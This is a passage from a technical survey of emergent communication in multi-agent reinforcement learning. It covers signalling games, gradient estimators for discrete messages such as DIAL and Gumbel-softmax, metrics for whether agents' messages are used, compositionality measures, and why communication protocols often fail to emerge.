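| 1 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 50.00% |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 50.02% |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 50.3% |
| 8 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 53.3% |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 66.6% |
| 11 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 87.4% |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

After step 1 the receiver ignores the signal, so the sender does not change in step 2. But the sender's signals still depend slightly on the state, so training leads the receiver to start using them. The agents settle on the sender's code only because the sender's initial lean was larger than the receiver's. If the receiver's had been larger, they would have settled on the opposite code, and if the two had cancelled exactly, they would have ended up pooling.

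The success rate barely changes for the first eight steps, then rises from 53 to 100 per cent over the next four. If the agents' initial preferences were a hundred times smaller, the rate would stay nearly flat for about eleven more steps. Real training is less regular because a network's output layer rescales these gradients and the agents have to estimate them from a limited number of games.

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed agents that learn only from individual wins and losses. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. Each agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, and after a win adds another of the same kind. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, a single win in state 1 with signal 1 raises p and a to 2/3 and leaves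 q and b at 1/2. The formula above then gives an expected success rate of 51.4 per cent.

Argiento and colleagues proved that these agents eventually reach a signalling system in the two-state game. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not always to its maximum. With five states and five signals, for example, the agents may end up using one signal for two states and two signals for a third state, which limits success to 80 per cent. Hu and colleagues showed that the agents have a positive probability of ending in any arrangement of this kind.

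Gradient methods also tend to produce signalling systems rather than pooling. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested several gradient methods, including PPO, a common method in deep reinforcement learning, on small signalling games. The methods generally reached strict equilibria, where a player who deviates alone always does worse, rather than non-strict ones such as pooling in Lewis's game. The paper's convergence proof covers only some of these methods, and only agents that start close enough to an equilibrium in which each state has its own signal.

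### Training a discrete message

A channel that sends bits has no useful gradient. If it sends m̂ = 1 whenever m is above 0, raising m from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't change m̂, so the factor dm̂/dm in the chain rule is zero. The same is true everywhere except at the threshold, where m̂ jumps and its derivative is infinite. Researchers therefore estimate the gradient. An estimate is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient, and it has high variance if single draws scatter widely around that average.

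The score-function estimate, also called REINFORCE, needs no gradient from the receiver. The sender draws a message at random and makes it more or less likely according to the reward R that follows. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) proved that this estimate is unbiased for a random bit h. If h is 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the estimate of the gradient with respect to m is (h − p)R.

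The method's weakness is the variance of its gradient estimates. Suppose p = 0.5 and the reward is 10 after a 1 and 9 after a 0. The true gradient is p(1 − p)(10 − 9) = 0.25, but the estimate is 5 when the sender draws a 1 and −4.5 when it draws a 0. It takes many draws for the average to settle near 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the reward makes both estimates exactly 0.25. In a real team, the reward also varies for reasons unrelated to the message, so a baseline reduces the variance without removing it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance also grows in proportion to the length of the vector the network draws.

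DIAL instead trains with a noisy channel that resembles a discrete one. Its discretise/regularise unit (DRU) works differently in training and in execution:

- in training, m̂ = logistic(m + n), where n is random noise, usually with a standard deviation of 2
- in execution, m̂ = 1 if m is above 0, and 0 otherwise

At m = 0, noise of −2 or +2 moves the message to 0.12 or 0.88, so the receiver learns little from it. At m = 6, the same noise gives 0.98 or almost 1. So the sender can communicate reliably only by pushing m far from zero, where the later switch to bits changes the message little. The gradient is unbiased for the noisy channel but biased for the discrete one, and the noise adds some variance.

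A straight-through estimate sends an actual bit during training as well, but computes the gradient as if the threshold had passed m on unchanged, with dm̂/dm = 1. The estimate has low variance but is biased. Bengio and colleagues point out that it has the right sign when it passes through one layer of such units, but not necessarily through more. *MuProp* (2015) reports that an unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks.

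For a message that is one symbol out of several, Jang and colleagues proposed the Gumbel-softmax. The sender gives each symbol i a probability πᵢ, adds random noise gᵢ to its logarithm, and computes

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the symbol with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ is equivalent to drawing one at random from the probabilities π. The formula replaces that single choice with a smooth mixture of symbols, and the temperature τ sets how smooth it is. For example, suppose the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.0, −0.3 and 0.5. The second symbol then has the largest sum, so it is drawn. At τ = 1, the receiver gets the mixture (0.30, 0.50, 0.09, 0.10), and at τ = 0.1 it gets (0.006, 0.994, 0, 0), which is almost entirely the second symbol.

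*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the smooth mixture but biased for the discrete message. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance, so Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In a straight-through version, the receiver gets the discrete symbol while the gradient comes from the mixture. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance for this version.

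Vector quantisation gives both agents a shared list of vectors, called a codebook. In van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu's *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), the encoder computes a vector z and the network replaces it with the nearest entry e. For agents, the message is the number of that entry, which takes two bits if the codebook has four entries. Suppose the entries are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the sender computes (0.8, 0.3). The receiver gets (1, 0), the nearest entry. The training algorithm copies the receiver's gradient at (1, 0) back to (0.8, 0.3) unchanged. If the resulting update raises the second number enough, for example to (0.8, 0.6), the message switches to the number for (1, 1).

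Copying the gradient is again a straight-through estimate, and *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes it as biased but effective. The estimate is better when z lies close to its codebook entry, so van den Oord and colleagues add two penalties. One pulls the entry towards z, and the other, called the commitment loss, pulls z towards the entry. Their results hardly changed when they varied the weight of the commitment loss between 0.1 and 2.

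### How the estimators compare

Biased estimates with low variance have often worked better than the unbiased score function. Jang and colleagues trained networks with two layers of discrete units to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The error was 73.1 with the score function, 61.8 with the straight-through estimate and 59.0 with the Gumbel-softmax. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* reports 2019 experiments in which agents communicated about sets of objects. Their success rates were 99.9 per cent with the Gumbel-softmax and 89.9 per cent with REINFORCE in one game, and 100 and 76.5 per cent in another. A better baseline raised REINFORCE to 98.7 per cent in the first game, so much of its disadvantage there came from variance.

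In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) compared five estimators inside DIAL. Two of them combine a noisy method with the straight-through idea, so the receiver gets real bits from the start. The table shows average returns over five runs per method in four tasks.

| Estimator | Matching numbers (maximum 5) | Flipped bits (maximum 10) | One listener | Several listeners |
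|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 4.97 | 5.14 | −23.5 | −26.8 |
| DIAL's noisy unit | 4.60 | 9.90 | −13.1 | −29.3 |
| Noisy unit with straight-through | 4.67 | 9.91 | −13.3 | −19.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4.59 | 9.89 | −14.1 | −19.6 |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 4.76 | 9.84 | −15.2 | −26.8 |

In the first task, five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255, broadcast eight bits, and must say whether all the numbers match. The plain straight-through estimate came close to the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations, while the others needed over 60,000. With the noisy methods, the sender first has to learn to produce outputs large enough to stand out from the noise.

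But the noise also helps the sender explore. In the second task, ten agents have to compare single bits over a channel that flips one bit in half of all messages, so they need a code with enough redundancy to survive the errors. Agents trained with any of the noisy methods found one, while those trained with the plain straight-through estimate sent the same message for both inputs and scored about as well as guessing.

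In the other two tasks, a speaker sees which landmark is the target and one or more listeners have to go there. The closer they get, the higher the return. With several listeners, agents can reach a return of about −30 without communicating, so three of the five methods gained little from their messages on average.

Vanneste and colleagues recommend the noisy unit with the straight-through estimate because it was the only method that did not fail in any task. But in their version of the one-listener task trained with ordinary Q-learning, it scored lower than the Gumbel-softmax (−30.0 versus −21.5), although the scores varied widely between runs.

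### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues first tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden takes one prisoner at random to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch, and can also announce that everyone has visited the room. The team gets a reward of 1 if the announcement is true and −1 if it is false. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch, which carries one bit. With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies.

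With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing. DIAL with parameter sharing was the fastest. From the third day on, the switch in its protocol shows whether one or two prisoners have visited. A third prisoner who sees the signal for two can make the announcement.

With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights again did best. RIAL without sharing did no better than agents that could not communicate, and DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL. Parameter sharing probably helps because a change to the shared weights changes how all the agents send and read messages, so they do not have to arrive at the same code separately.

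The other two games used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. In the first, each of two agents sees a red or green digit, sends one bit and then picks one of two actions. The reward depends on the colour of both digits and on whether each is odd or even. Knowing whether the partner's digit is odd or even is worth twice as much as knowing its colour, so the best use of the bit is to signal odd or even. DIAL with shared weights learned to do this, while RIAL fluctuated around poorer protocols.

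Foerster and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler game, in which each agent sees a random bit and the reward is 1 or −1 depending on both bits and the receiver's action. Until the receiver acts on the messages, every message leads to an average reward of 0. A RIAL sender that predicts a reward of 0 then has an average error of 0 whatever it sends, so it learns nothing.

In DIAL, the reward in the sender's gradient is multiplied by dQ/dm̂, the rate at which the receiver's value estimate changes with the message. This rate varies with the receiver's observation and action, so the positive and negative cases no longer cancel. The receiver's estimates must still respond slightly to the message, as they usually do with random starting weights, but its actions don't have to respond yet.

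In the second digit game, two agents each see a digit and have five steps to tell each other which digit they see, sending one bit per step. The last bit arrives too late to use, so each agent has four useful bits, enough for 16 messages. DIAL with shared weights learned a binary code for the ten digits, but RIAL failed to learn. However, in recent tests by Chauhan and Bera that limited every method to two bits, RIAL did at least as well as a version of DIAL.

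These experiments also showed why DIAL needs noise. Without it, the sender in the switch riddle produced values near the middle of the range, which the threshold would later distort. Adding noise split the values into two clear groups. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeds 2, the receiver can reliably distinguish only two messages, so the channel carries about one bit.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much the sender gains by packing extra information into the real number it sends during training. When Foerster and colleagues cut the second digit game to a single usable bit, a noise level of 0.5 was too low to stop the sender from packing in extra information about the digit. Performance fell to about 70 per cent of its training level once the channel carried only bits. With four usable bits, performance did not fall at the same noise level.

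### What DIAL needs during training

DIAL updates the sender according to how the receiver's error changes with the message. The training algorithm computes this by working backwards through the receiver's network, which requires the receiver's weights and the activations from the episode. These are easy to get when one program trains all the agents in a simulator. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that not every real problem can be solved this way.

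The requirement is unrealistic when different companies build the agents and will not share their networks. It also cannot be met when the receiver is a person or a conventional program, neither of which has a gradient to pass back. Robots that keep learning while they work could in principle return gradients by radio, but each two-bit message would require sending back two real numbers, or 64 bits in total at the usual precision.

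The algorithm also needs a description of how the channel changes a message, which is difficult to provide when interference is unpredictable. Vanneste and colleagues describe a workaround by Freed and others, in which a randomised encoder and decoder make a discrete channel behave like a continuous one with added noise.

DIAL also assumes that the agents share a goal, because each update changes the sender to lower the receiver's error. If the prey in Singh and colleagues' hunting game had received gradients from the predators, training would have pushed it to reveal its location.

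Learning from reward alone avoids these requirements. Bengio and colleagues point out that the score-function estimate only needs the final outcome to be broadcast to every unit, with no gradient passing between units. A sender can use this estimate with any receiver, even without access to its internals, but needs many more episodes to average out the variance.

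## How to tell whether the signals mean anything

A message can be useful to the receiver, decodable by a researcher or structured like a language, and one of these properties does not guarantee the others. It is useful if the receiver does better because of it. It is decodable if someone with a record of the messages can work out what the sender saw or did. It is structured like a language if its parts have their own meanings and combine into larger ones, as in "blue square". The observer's four symbols are useful to the vehicle and easy to decode, but each stands for a whole sector and has no meaningful parts.

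### Why a higher reward is not enough

Researchers usually infer that agents are communicating when they get more reward with a channel than without one. But a channel also adds weights to the network, and a larger network may learn the task better even if the messages are worthless. The systems being compared often differ in other ways. IC3Net, for example, outperformed CommNet but was also trained with a different reward, and the agents in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did better after training on language even when they could not communicate.

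A better control keeps the network the same and removes only the information in the messages. In *Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication*, Gupta, Hazra and Dukkipati (2020) trained traffic-light controllers at ten simulated junctions. Each controller sees the traffic at its own junction and broadcasts a string of bits to its neighbours every second. When every message was set to zeros throughout training, the same network learned more slowly and its final reward was about 85 points lower. They also compared their system with controllers that learned separately, but those used a different training algorithm, so that comparison could not isolate the effect of the messages.

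They then trained a controller that could not use its own view of the traffic. The average reward fell only from −65 to −75, but it dropped to −170 when a neighbouring controller was blind as well. This suggests that messages from neighbours made up for the missing view. Testing a blind controller without messages would have shown how much that view mattered.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) consider it strong evidence of communication when agents earn more reward with a channel than without one. They recommend training the agents from scratch in both conditions. A lack of improvement proves little, because agents can sometimes coordinate just as well by settling on a fixed convention. Reward is a good measure of communication in a game like Lewis's, because the receiver knows only the message, but it is a much cruder measure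 when receivers can also see and move for themselves.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently when the message changes. Almost any pair of agents with a channel meets both conditions slightly, so it is more useful to measure how strongly they meet them than whether they do.

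One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between the sender's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the sender sends m and then takes action a. The result is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the message always reveals which of two equally likely actions the sender will take.

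The causal influence of communication (CIC) measures listening. The researcher holds a game fixed, swaps in each possible message and records the receiver's action probabilities π(a | o, m), where o is everything else the receiver observes. Then:

CIC = average over games of Σₘ Σₐ p(m) π(a | o, m) ln [π(a | o, m) / π̄(a | o)]

Here π̄(a | o) is the receiver's probability of action a, averaged over all messages with weights p(m). Lowe and colleagues take p(m) from the sender's policy. But if the sender would always choose the same message in a given game, that message gets all the weight, and CIC is zero however strongly the receiver's actions depend on the messages. Weighting all messages equally avoids this problem.

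Suppose two cars meet at a junction. The sender goes half the time, and its signal matches its action in nine cases out of ten. The receiver goes with probability 0.7 whichever signal arrives. With equal weights on the signals, the joint probabilities are:

| | Sender goes | Sender brakes | Receiver goes | Receiver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Signal 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

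Speaker consistency is 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.37, more than half the maximum. CIC is 0 because the receiver's two rows are identical. A researcher could predict the sender's move from its signal, but the signal doesn't help prevent a crash. If the receiver's probability of going were instead 0.1 after signal 1 and 0.9 after signal 2, CIC would also be 0.37.

Lowe and colleagues show that correlating the sender's messages with the receiver's actions over many games can fail to detect that the receiver is listening. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully, the receiver picks the best reply, and the rewards change randomly from game to game. Action 1 is then the best reply to a given message in half the games and action 2 in the other half, so the average correlation is zero even though the receiver uses every message. CIC avoids this problem by comparing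 messages within one game.

### Messages that reflected actions but changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues tried these measures on pairs of agents playing matrix games, in which a table gives both agents' rewards for every combination of actions. The agents see the whole table, send one message each and then act at the same time. Their interests overlap only partly. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions and 4, 6 or 10 possible messages, and they learned by REINFORCE over 250,000 games.

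When the table stayed the same in every game, the agents learned to coordinate (or compete) without signalling, and speaker consistency stayed close to zero. When every game had a new random table, speaker consistency rose to between 0.20 and 0.54, compared with at most 0.016 for random messages. In the two-action games, one agent appeared to announce its next move.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced each message with a random one before it reached the receiver, so the sender's messages could not affect the game. They also tried leaving the weights that produce messages untrained and giving messages a separate network. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

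| Training | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Reward, 4 actions | Reward, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Untrained message weights | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Separate message network | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

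Scrambling the messages changed neither the reward nor the speaker consistency by more than the margin of error, so the correlation between messages and actions can't have developed because it was useful. Lowe and colleagues trace it to the layers that actions and messages share. Training makes the last hidden layer produce clearly different activations for situations that call for different actions. Even random message weights then tend to turn those differences into different messages. Most of the correlation disappears when messages have their own network.

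The CIC values confirmed that messages hardly affected the receivers' actions. The formula gives zero when messages have no effect, but the published values never fall below the natural logarithm of the number of messages, so only the excess over that floor is informative. The excess averaged 0.022 with two actions and 0.005 with four, and was not measurable with eight. In the two-action games, 89 per cent of values were within 2 per cent of the floor, so a minority of messages may have had some influence.

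The agents had little reason to use each other's messages, because the reward table, which both could see, already revealed most of what the messages contained. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict the partner's action, and these did almost as well without the partner's message as with it. The result might be different in a task like the vehicle's, where only the sender knows where the goal is. Lowe and colleagues expect this failure to be possible wherever actions and messages share layers, but they don't claim that it is common.

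Speaker consistency provides almost no evidence of communication when agents send their hidden activations as messages. CommNet agents act on the same vector they send, so the message will reflect the sender's behaviour even if every receiver ignores it. Researchers therefore have to test whether the messages affect the receiver.

### Silencing, shuffling and replacing hidden vectors

Nobody can test every possible value of a 64-number vector, so researchers usually alter trained agents' messages and measure how performance changes. The table compares the main tests with retraining and probes, which are small models used to look for information in the messages.

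| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing: set the message to zeros | whether the trained receiver depends on that input | whether the content helped, since zeros may be an unfamiliar input |
| Shuffling: deliver a real message from another episode or agent | whether the message has to match the situation | which part of the message matters |
| Replacing: deliver noise of the same scale | whether the receiver needs more than numbers of the usual size | whether the noise itself did the damage |
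| Retraining with blank or random messages | whether communication raises the reward that training can reach | what the messages contain |
| Probing: predict a task variable from the message | whether the information is present in readable form | whether the receiver uses it |

Silencing is a popular test, but its results are easy to misread. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) reports that trained agents in a small grid world succeeded less often when every message was set to 0, and concludes that they used the messages. Lowe and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because neural networks can fail on any input unlike those they trained on, even if that input never carried useful information. Here 0 was also an ordinary message, so the receiver had processed it before, but perhaps not in situations where the sender would have sent something else.

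*Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) combines several tests. A stationary scout sees which of two corridors contains a hazard, and a navigator has to choose a corridor without seeing the hazard. The scout sends 64 hidden activations from a pretrained image encoder. Only the navigator learns from reward, so this experiment tests listening rather than the emergence of a code. The table shows how often trained navigators chose the clear corridor, alongside results for a comparison navigator that received the correct answer as a single number.

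| Message at test time | Hidden vector | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Content set to zero | 0.507 | 0.547 |
| Real message from another simulation | 0.492 | 0.547 |
| Noise of the same scale | 0.458 | 0.555 |

Every kind of tampering reduced the navigators' accuracy to roughly chance. Shuffling gives the strongest evidence because it substituted a genuine message and removed only the connection to the current episode. Retraining supports the same conclusion, since navigators that trained with contentless messages chose correctly 49.6 per cent of the time.

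In a simpler grid version, tampering ruined 10 of 12 successful policies. The other two had an informative message and a high success rate, but they did not need the message because they had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if it was blocked.

Tampering with messages can also worsen the performance of agents that gain nothing from communication. In an earlier set-up, the navigator received the correct answer but still picked the clear corridor only about half the time. Flipping that answer never changed its choice of corridor, but cut how often it reached the goal from 100 to 41 per cent. The message strongly influenced how the navigator moved, and CIC would probably have registered that influence, but the navigator did not use the information in the message.

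Researchers can also remove or change parts of a message. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find paths through a maze without colliding. Before each move, the agents exchange four rounds of messages. Each message contains a hidden feature vector and the sender's current intent, a set of preferences over moves that the sender revises after every round. Removing the hidden vector from trained agents' messages lowered success only a little, but removing the intent lowered it sharply in large teams. Repeating the initial intent in every round was about as bad as sending none, so the receivers depended on the revisions. Vyaltsev and colleagues point out that these tests show what the trained agents rely on, and that agents retrained without the intent might learn to put the same information into the hidden vector.

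### Reading a message with a probe

A probe is usually a linear model that a researcher trains to predict a task variable from the message. Wang and colleagues' probe predicted from the scout's vector whether a hazard was in view, and it was right 93.5 per cent of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 85.7 per cent of the time. The probe removed a little over half of the errors left by that simpler method.

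A probe can fail even when the information is present. When Wang and colleagues moved from simulation to a real camera, a probe trained on simulated images and used with a fixed threshold did no better than chance. Its scores still ranked images with and without the hazard almost correctly, so the information had survived and the threshold was wrong. After they refitted the probe on 53 real images, it reached 93 per cent balanced accuracy in a separate session.

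A successful probe, however, doesn't show whether the receiver uses the message, and neither do most attempts to decode messages by looking for correlations. Gupta and colleagues found that a controller's messages fell into clusters according to which action a neighbouring controller took, and concluded that the messages referred to actions. But neighbouring junctions share traffic, so a queue on the road between them could affect both the message and the neighbour's action, even if the neighbour ignored the message.

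In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) suggest using causal interventions to decode learned messages and warn that explanations of trained networks can be illusory. For example, a researcher could change the message vector only along the direction that a probe uses to detect the hazard, then check whether the navigator switches corridors. If it does, the probe has found something that the navigator also uses.

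### Codes that work without being compositional

A language is compositional if the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Someone who knows "red" and "circle" can understand "red circle" without having heard the phrase before. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents develop such a language when they only need to solve a task.

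The game used by Kottur and colleagues has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, but the answerer doesn't know which two. In each of two rounds, both agents send one symbol, and then the questioner guesses. Each agent earns 1 if the questioner gets both attributes right and loses 10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

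| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right on unseen objects | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | erased between rounds | 74.4% | 94.9% |

All three pairs of agents scored 100 per cent on the training objects, but they used very different codes. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. A filled red triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. This code is effectively a list of names, so it has no entry for a new object.

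Kottur and colleagues gave the questioner 3 symbols and the answerer 12, matching the three attributes and twelve values, and expected a compositional code to emerge. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it wanted. The answerer then used its two symbols jointly to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations of values. Neither of these symbols meant anything alone, and the same symbol stood for different attributes in different tasks.

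The agents developed a compositional language only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. The questioner then used one symbol to ask about colour, one for shape and one for style, and each of the answerer's symbols had a fixed meaning for each question. Symbol 1, for example, meant blue when the question was about colour and triangle when it was about shape. The researchers changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

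Even with the compositional code, the agents failed on a quarter of the unseen objects. The questioner usually asked the right questions, but the answerer gave wrong answers, probably because its network misread unfamiliar combinations of attributes. The test on unseen objects therefore measures the agents' perception as well as their code.

A large vocabulary lets agents solve the task without reusing any parts. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), who review about ten years of this research in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, conclude that a compositional code requires a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings. A hidden vector of 128 real numbers has far more capacity than Kottur and colleagues' largest vocabulary, so we have little reason to expect it to be compositional without another constraint.

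### Topographic similarity

The most common direct measure of this structure is topographic similarity, or topsim. It is based on the idea that similar meanings should have similar messages. For every pair of objects, a researcher computes the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages. The distance between messages is usually the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Topsim is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

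Here are two codes for four objects:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 11 | 11 |
| Blue square | 12 | 22 |
| Red circle | 21 | 12 |
| Red square | 22 | 21 |

Both codes give every object its own message, so a receiver could score 100 per cent with either. In code A, the first symbol marks the colour and the second the shape. Two messages differ in as many symbols as their objects differ in attributes, so topsim is 1. In code B, the meaning of the second symbol depends on the first. For example, a 1 in second place means blue if the first symbol is 1, but red if the first symbol is 2. Blue circle and blue square differ only in shape, but their messages differ in both symbols. Topsim for this code is −0.5.

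Of the 35 main studies that Bailey and colleagues compare, 26 use topsim and 26 test whether agents can communicate about new combinations of familiar attributes. Twenty include some inspection of messages by eye, and 12 use other measures.

Topsim can underrate languages that people would call compositional. If a sender could say either "blue circle" or "circle blue", two messages with the same meaning would look very different. Synonyms cause the same problem, and words with several meanings cause the opposite one, since identical messages then have different meanings. Bailey and colleagues also discuss negation, where one extra word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

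Topsim also needs a list of the attributes that matter, which photographs don't come with. Two of the studies instead used a pretrained vision network to measure how similar the images were. In both, topsim poorly predicted how well the agents performed on new images.

The two popular measures disagree in other settings too. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which agents handled new combinations although their code scored low on topsim and related measures of structure. They also cite work in which a compositional code was necessary for handling new combinations but not sufficient. The agents may have divided the world into concepts other than the ones the researchers had in mind.

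One alternative, tree reconstruction error, measures how well a message can be rebuilt from its parts. In a comparison on artificial languages, it was the only one of seven measures that correctly classified every language as compositional or non-compositional. But the researcher must know both the basic concepts and the order in which they combine, which limits the measure to simple tasks.

Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field settle on topsim and tests with new combinations. They also recommend developing versions of topsim that use other distances, such as one that ignores word order, and running experiments with larger agents, because most of the senders in the studies they review have fewer than six million weights.

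Neither measure replaces the tests of listening. Topsim depends only on the sender's messages, so a sender using code A would score 1 even if the receiver ignored them. Even an untrained sender might score well if the researcher measured distance between hidden vectors, because a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Success with new combinations involves the receiver, but an agent that can see and move for itself may succeed without the message, as two of Wang and colleagues' navigators did.

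## Why agents often fail to find a protocol

Agents are rewarded for communicating only when the sender's messages are informative and the receiver acts on them, so both have to try something new at about the same time before either benefits. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem, and Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, call it a chicken-and-egg problem. Foerster and colleagues note that if the receiver misreads a useful message, this can even discourage the sender from repeating it.

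Every task with free messages has a counterpart to the pooling equilibria of Lewis's game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that adding a free channel to a game preserves all its old equilibria, because the sender can send meaningless messages while the receiver ignores them. Game theorists call this babbling. When training ends with an unused channel, the agents may well have reached a bad equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán argues that a larger channel would not solve the problem.

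If the agents' interests conflict, the protocols available to them may also convey less information. In a standard model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants its act to equal the state, and the sender wants the act to be higher by b. In equilibrium, the sender can only indicate which of N intervals contains the state, where N is a whole number satisfying 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A conflict of b = 0.05 allows at most three intervals, and b = 0.25 allows only one, which is babbling.

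This limit applies only to protocols that have stopped changing, although Garrido-Merchán calls it a hard limit that no architecture can exceed. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) simulated a sender that learns by Q-learning and a receiver that always gives the best reply to the sender's current policy. When the two agents' interests conflicted, the sender's code kept changing, and both agents earned more than in the best equilibrium.

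### When ignoring the channel is the best reply

In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, even a faint correlation between signals and states was enough to start learning. It may not be enough when one state is more common. Suppose state 1 occurs 70 per cent of the time and an untrained sender's signal happens to match the state 60 per cent of the time. A receiver that follows the signal is right in 60 per cent of games, while one that always picks act 1 is right in 70 per cent. Following the signal is better only once it matches the state more than 70 per cent of the time. Until then, the receiver learns to ignore the channel, and the sender gets no gradient to learn from because its messages don't affect what the receiver does.

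Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) argue in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that whenever a task has a single best policy without communication, receivers should ignore messages that are close enough to random. Designers often reward agents for varying their choices so that they explore. When this reward also covers messages, it makes the problem worse by pushing the messages towards randomness.

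Eccles and colleagues measured how often communication fails to develop without special help. In their first task, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener sees another digit and has to name the sum. Each learned from reward alone. In all 50 runs, the agents failed to communicate and earned an average reward of 0.1, which is what a listener gets by guessing the speaker's digit. Because the ten digits are about equally common, any reliable correlation between symbols and digits would have helped the listener to some extent, but throughout training neither agent had much to gain from using the channel.

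In the second task, one agent can see which tunnel contains treasure but cannot reach it, and the other can reach the treasure but has to search for it. Only 28 per cent of 50 runs with communication did better than the best of 50 runs without it. Agents that did communicate often stopped at a partial solution, such as reporting on one tunnel and leaving the partner to search the rest. This also happened with the extra training terms that Eccles and colleagues designed to encourage signalling and listening.

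### Codes that stop improving

Partial solutions are common in much simpler agents too. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated the urn learners that Argiento and colleagues analysed, which add a ball after each win. With four states and four signals, as in the observer's task, 21.9 per cent of 1,000 runs still had a success rate below 80 per cent after a million games. Their success rate approached about three in four, as in the partial pooling example with the observer and the vehicle. With eight states and signals, 59.4 per cent of runs failed.

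More practice barely helped. In the four-state game, the failure rate was 23.2 per cent after 100,000 games, and 19 of 100 runs still failed after 100 million. A spare signal helped much more, cutting failures from 18.5 to 3 per cent in a separate set of runs, because the agents could use it for a state that the other signals didn't cover. Removing one ball after each loss cut failures to 0.8 per cent by letting the agents forget poor conventions, but removing two raised them to 24 per cent.

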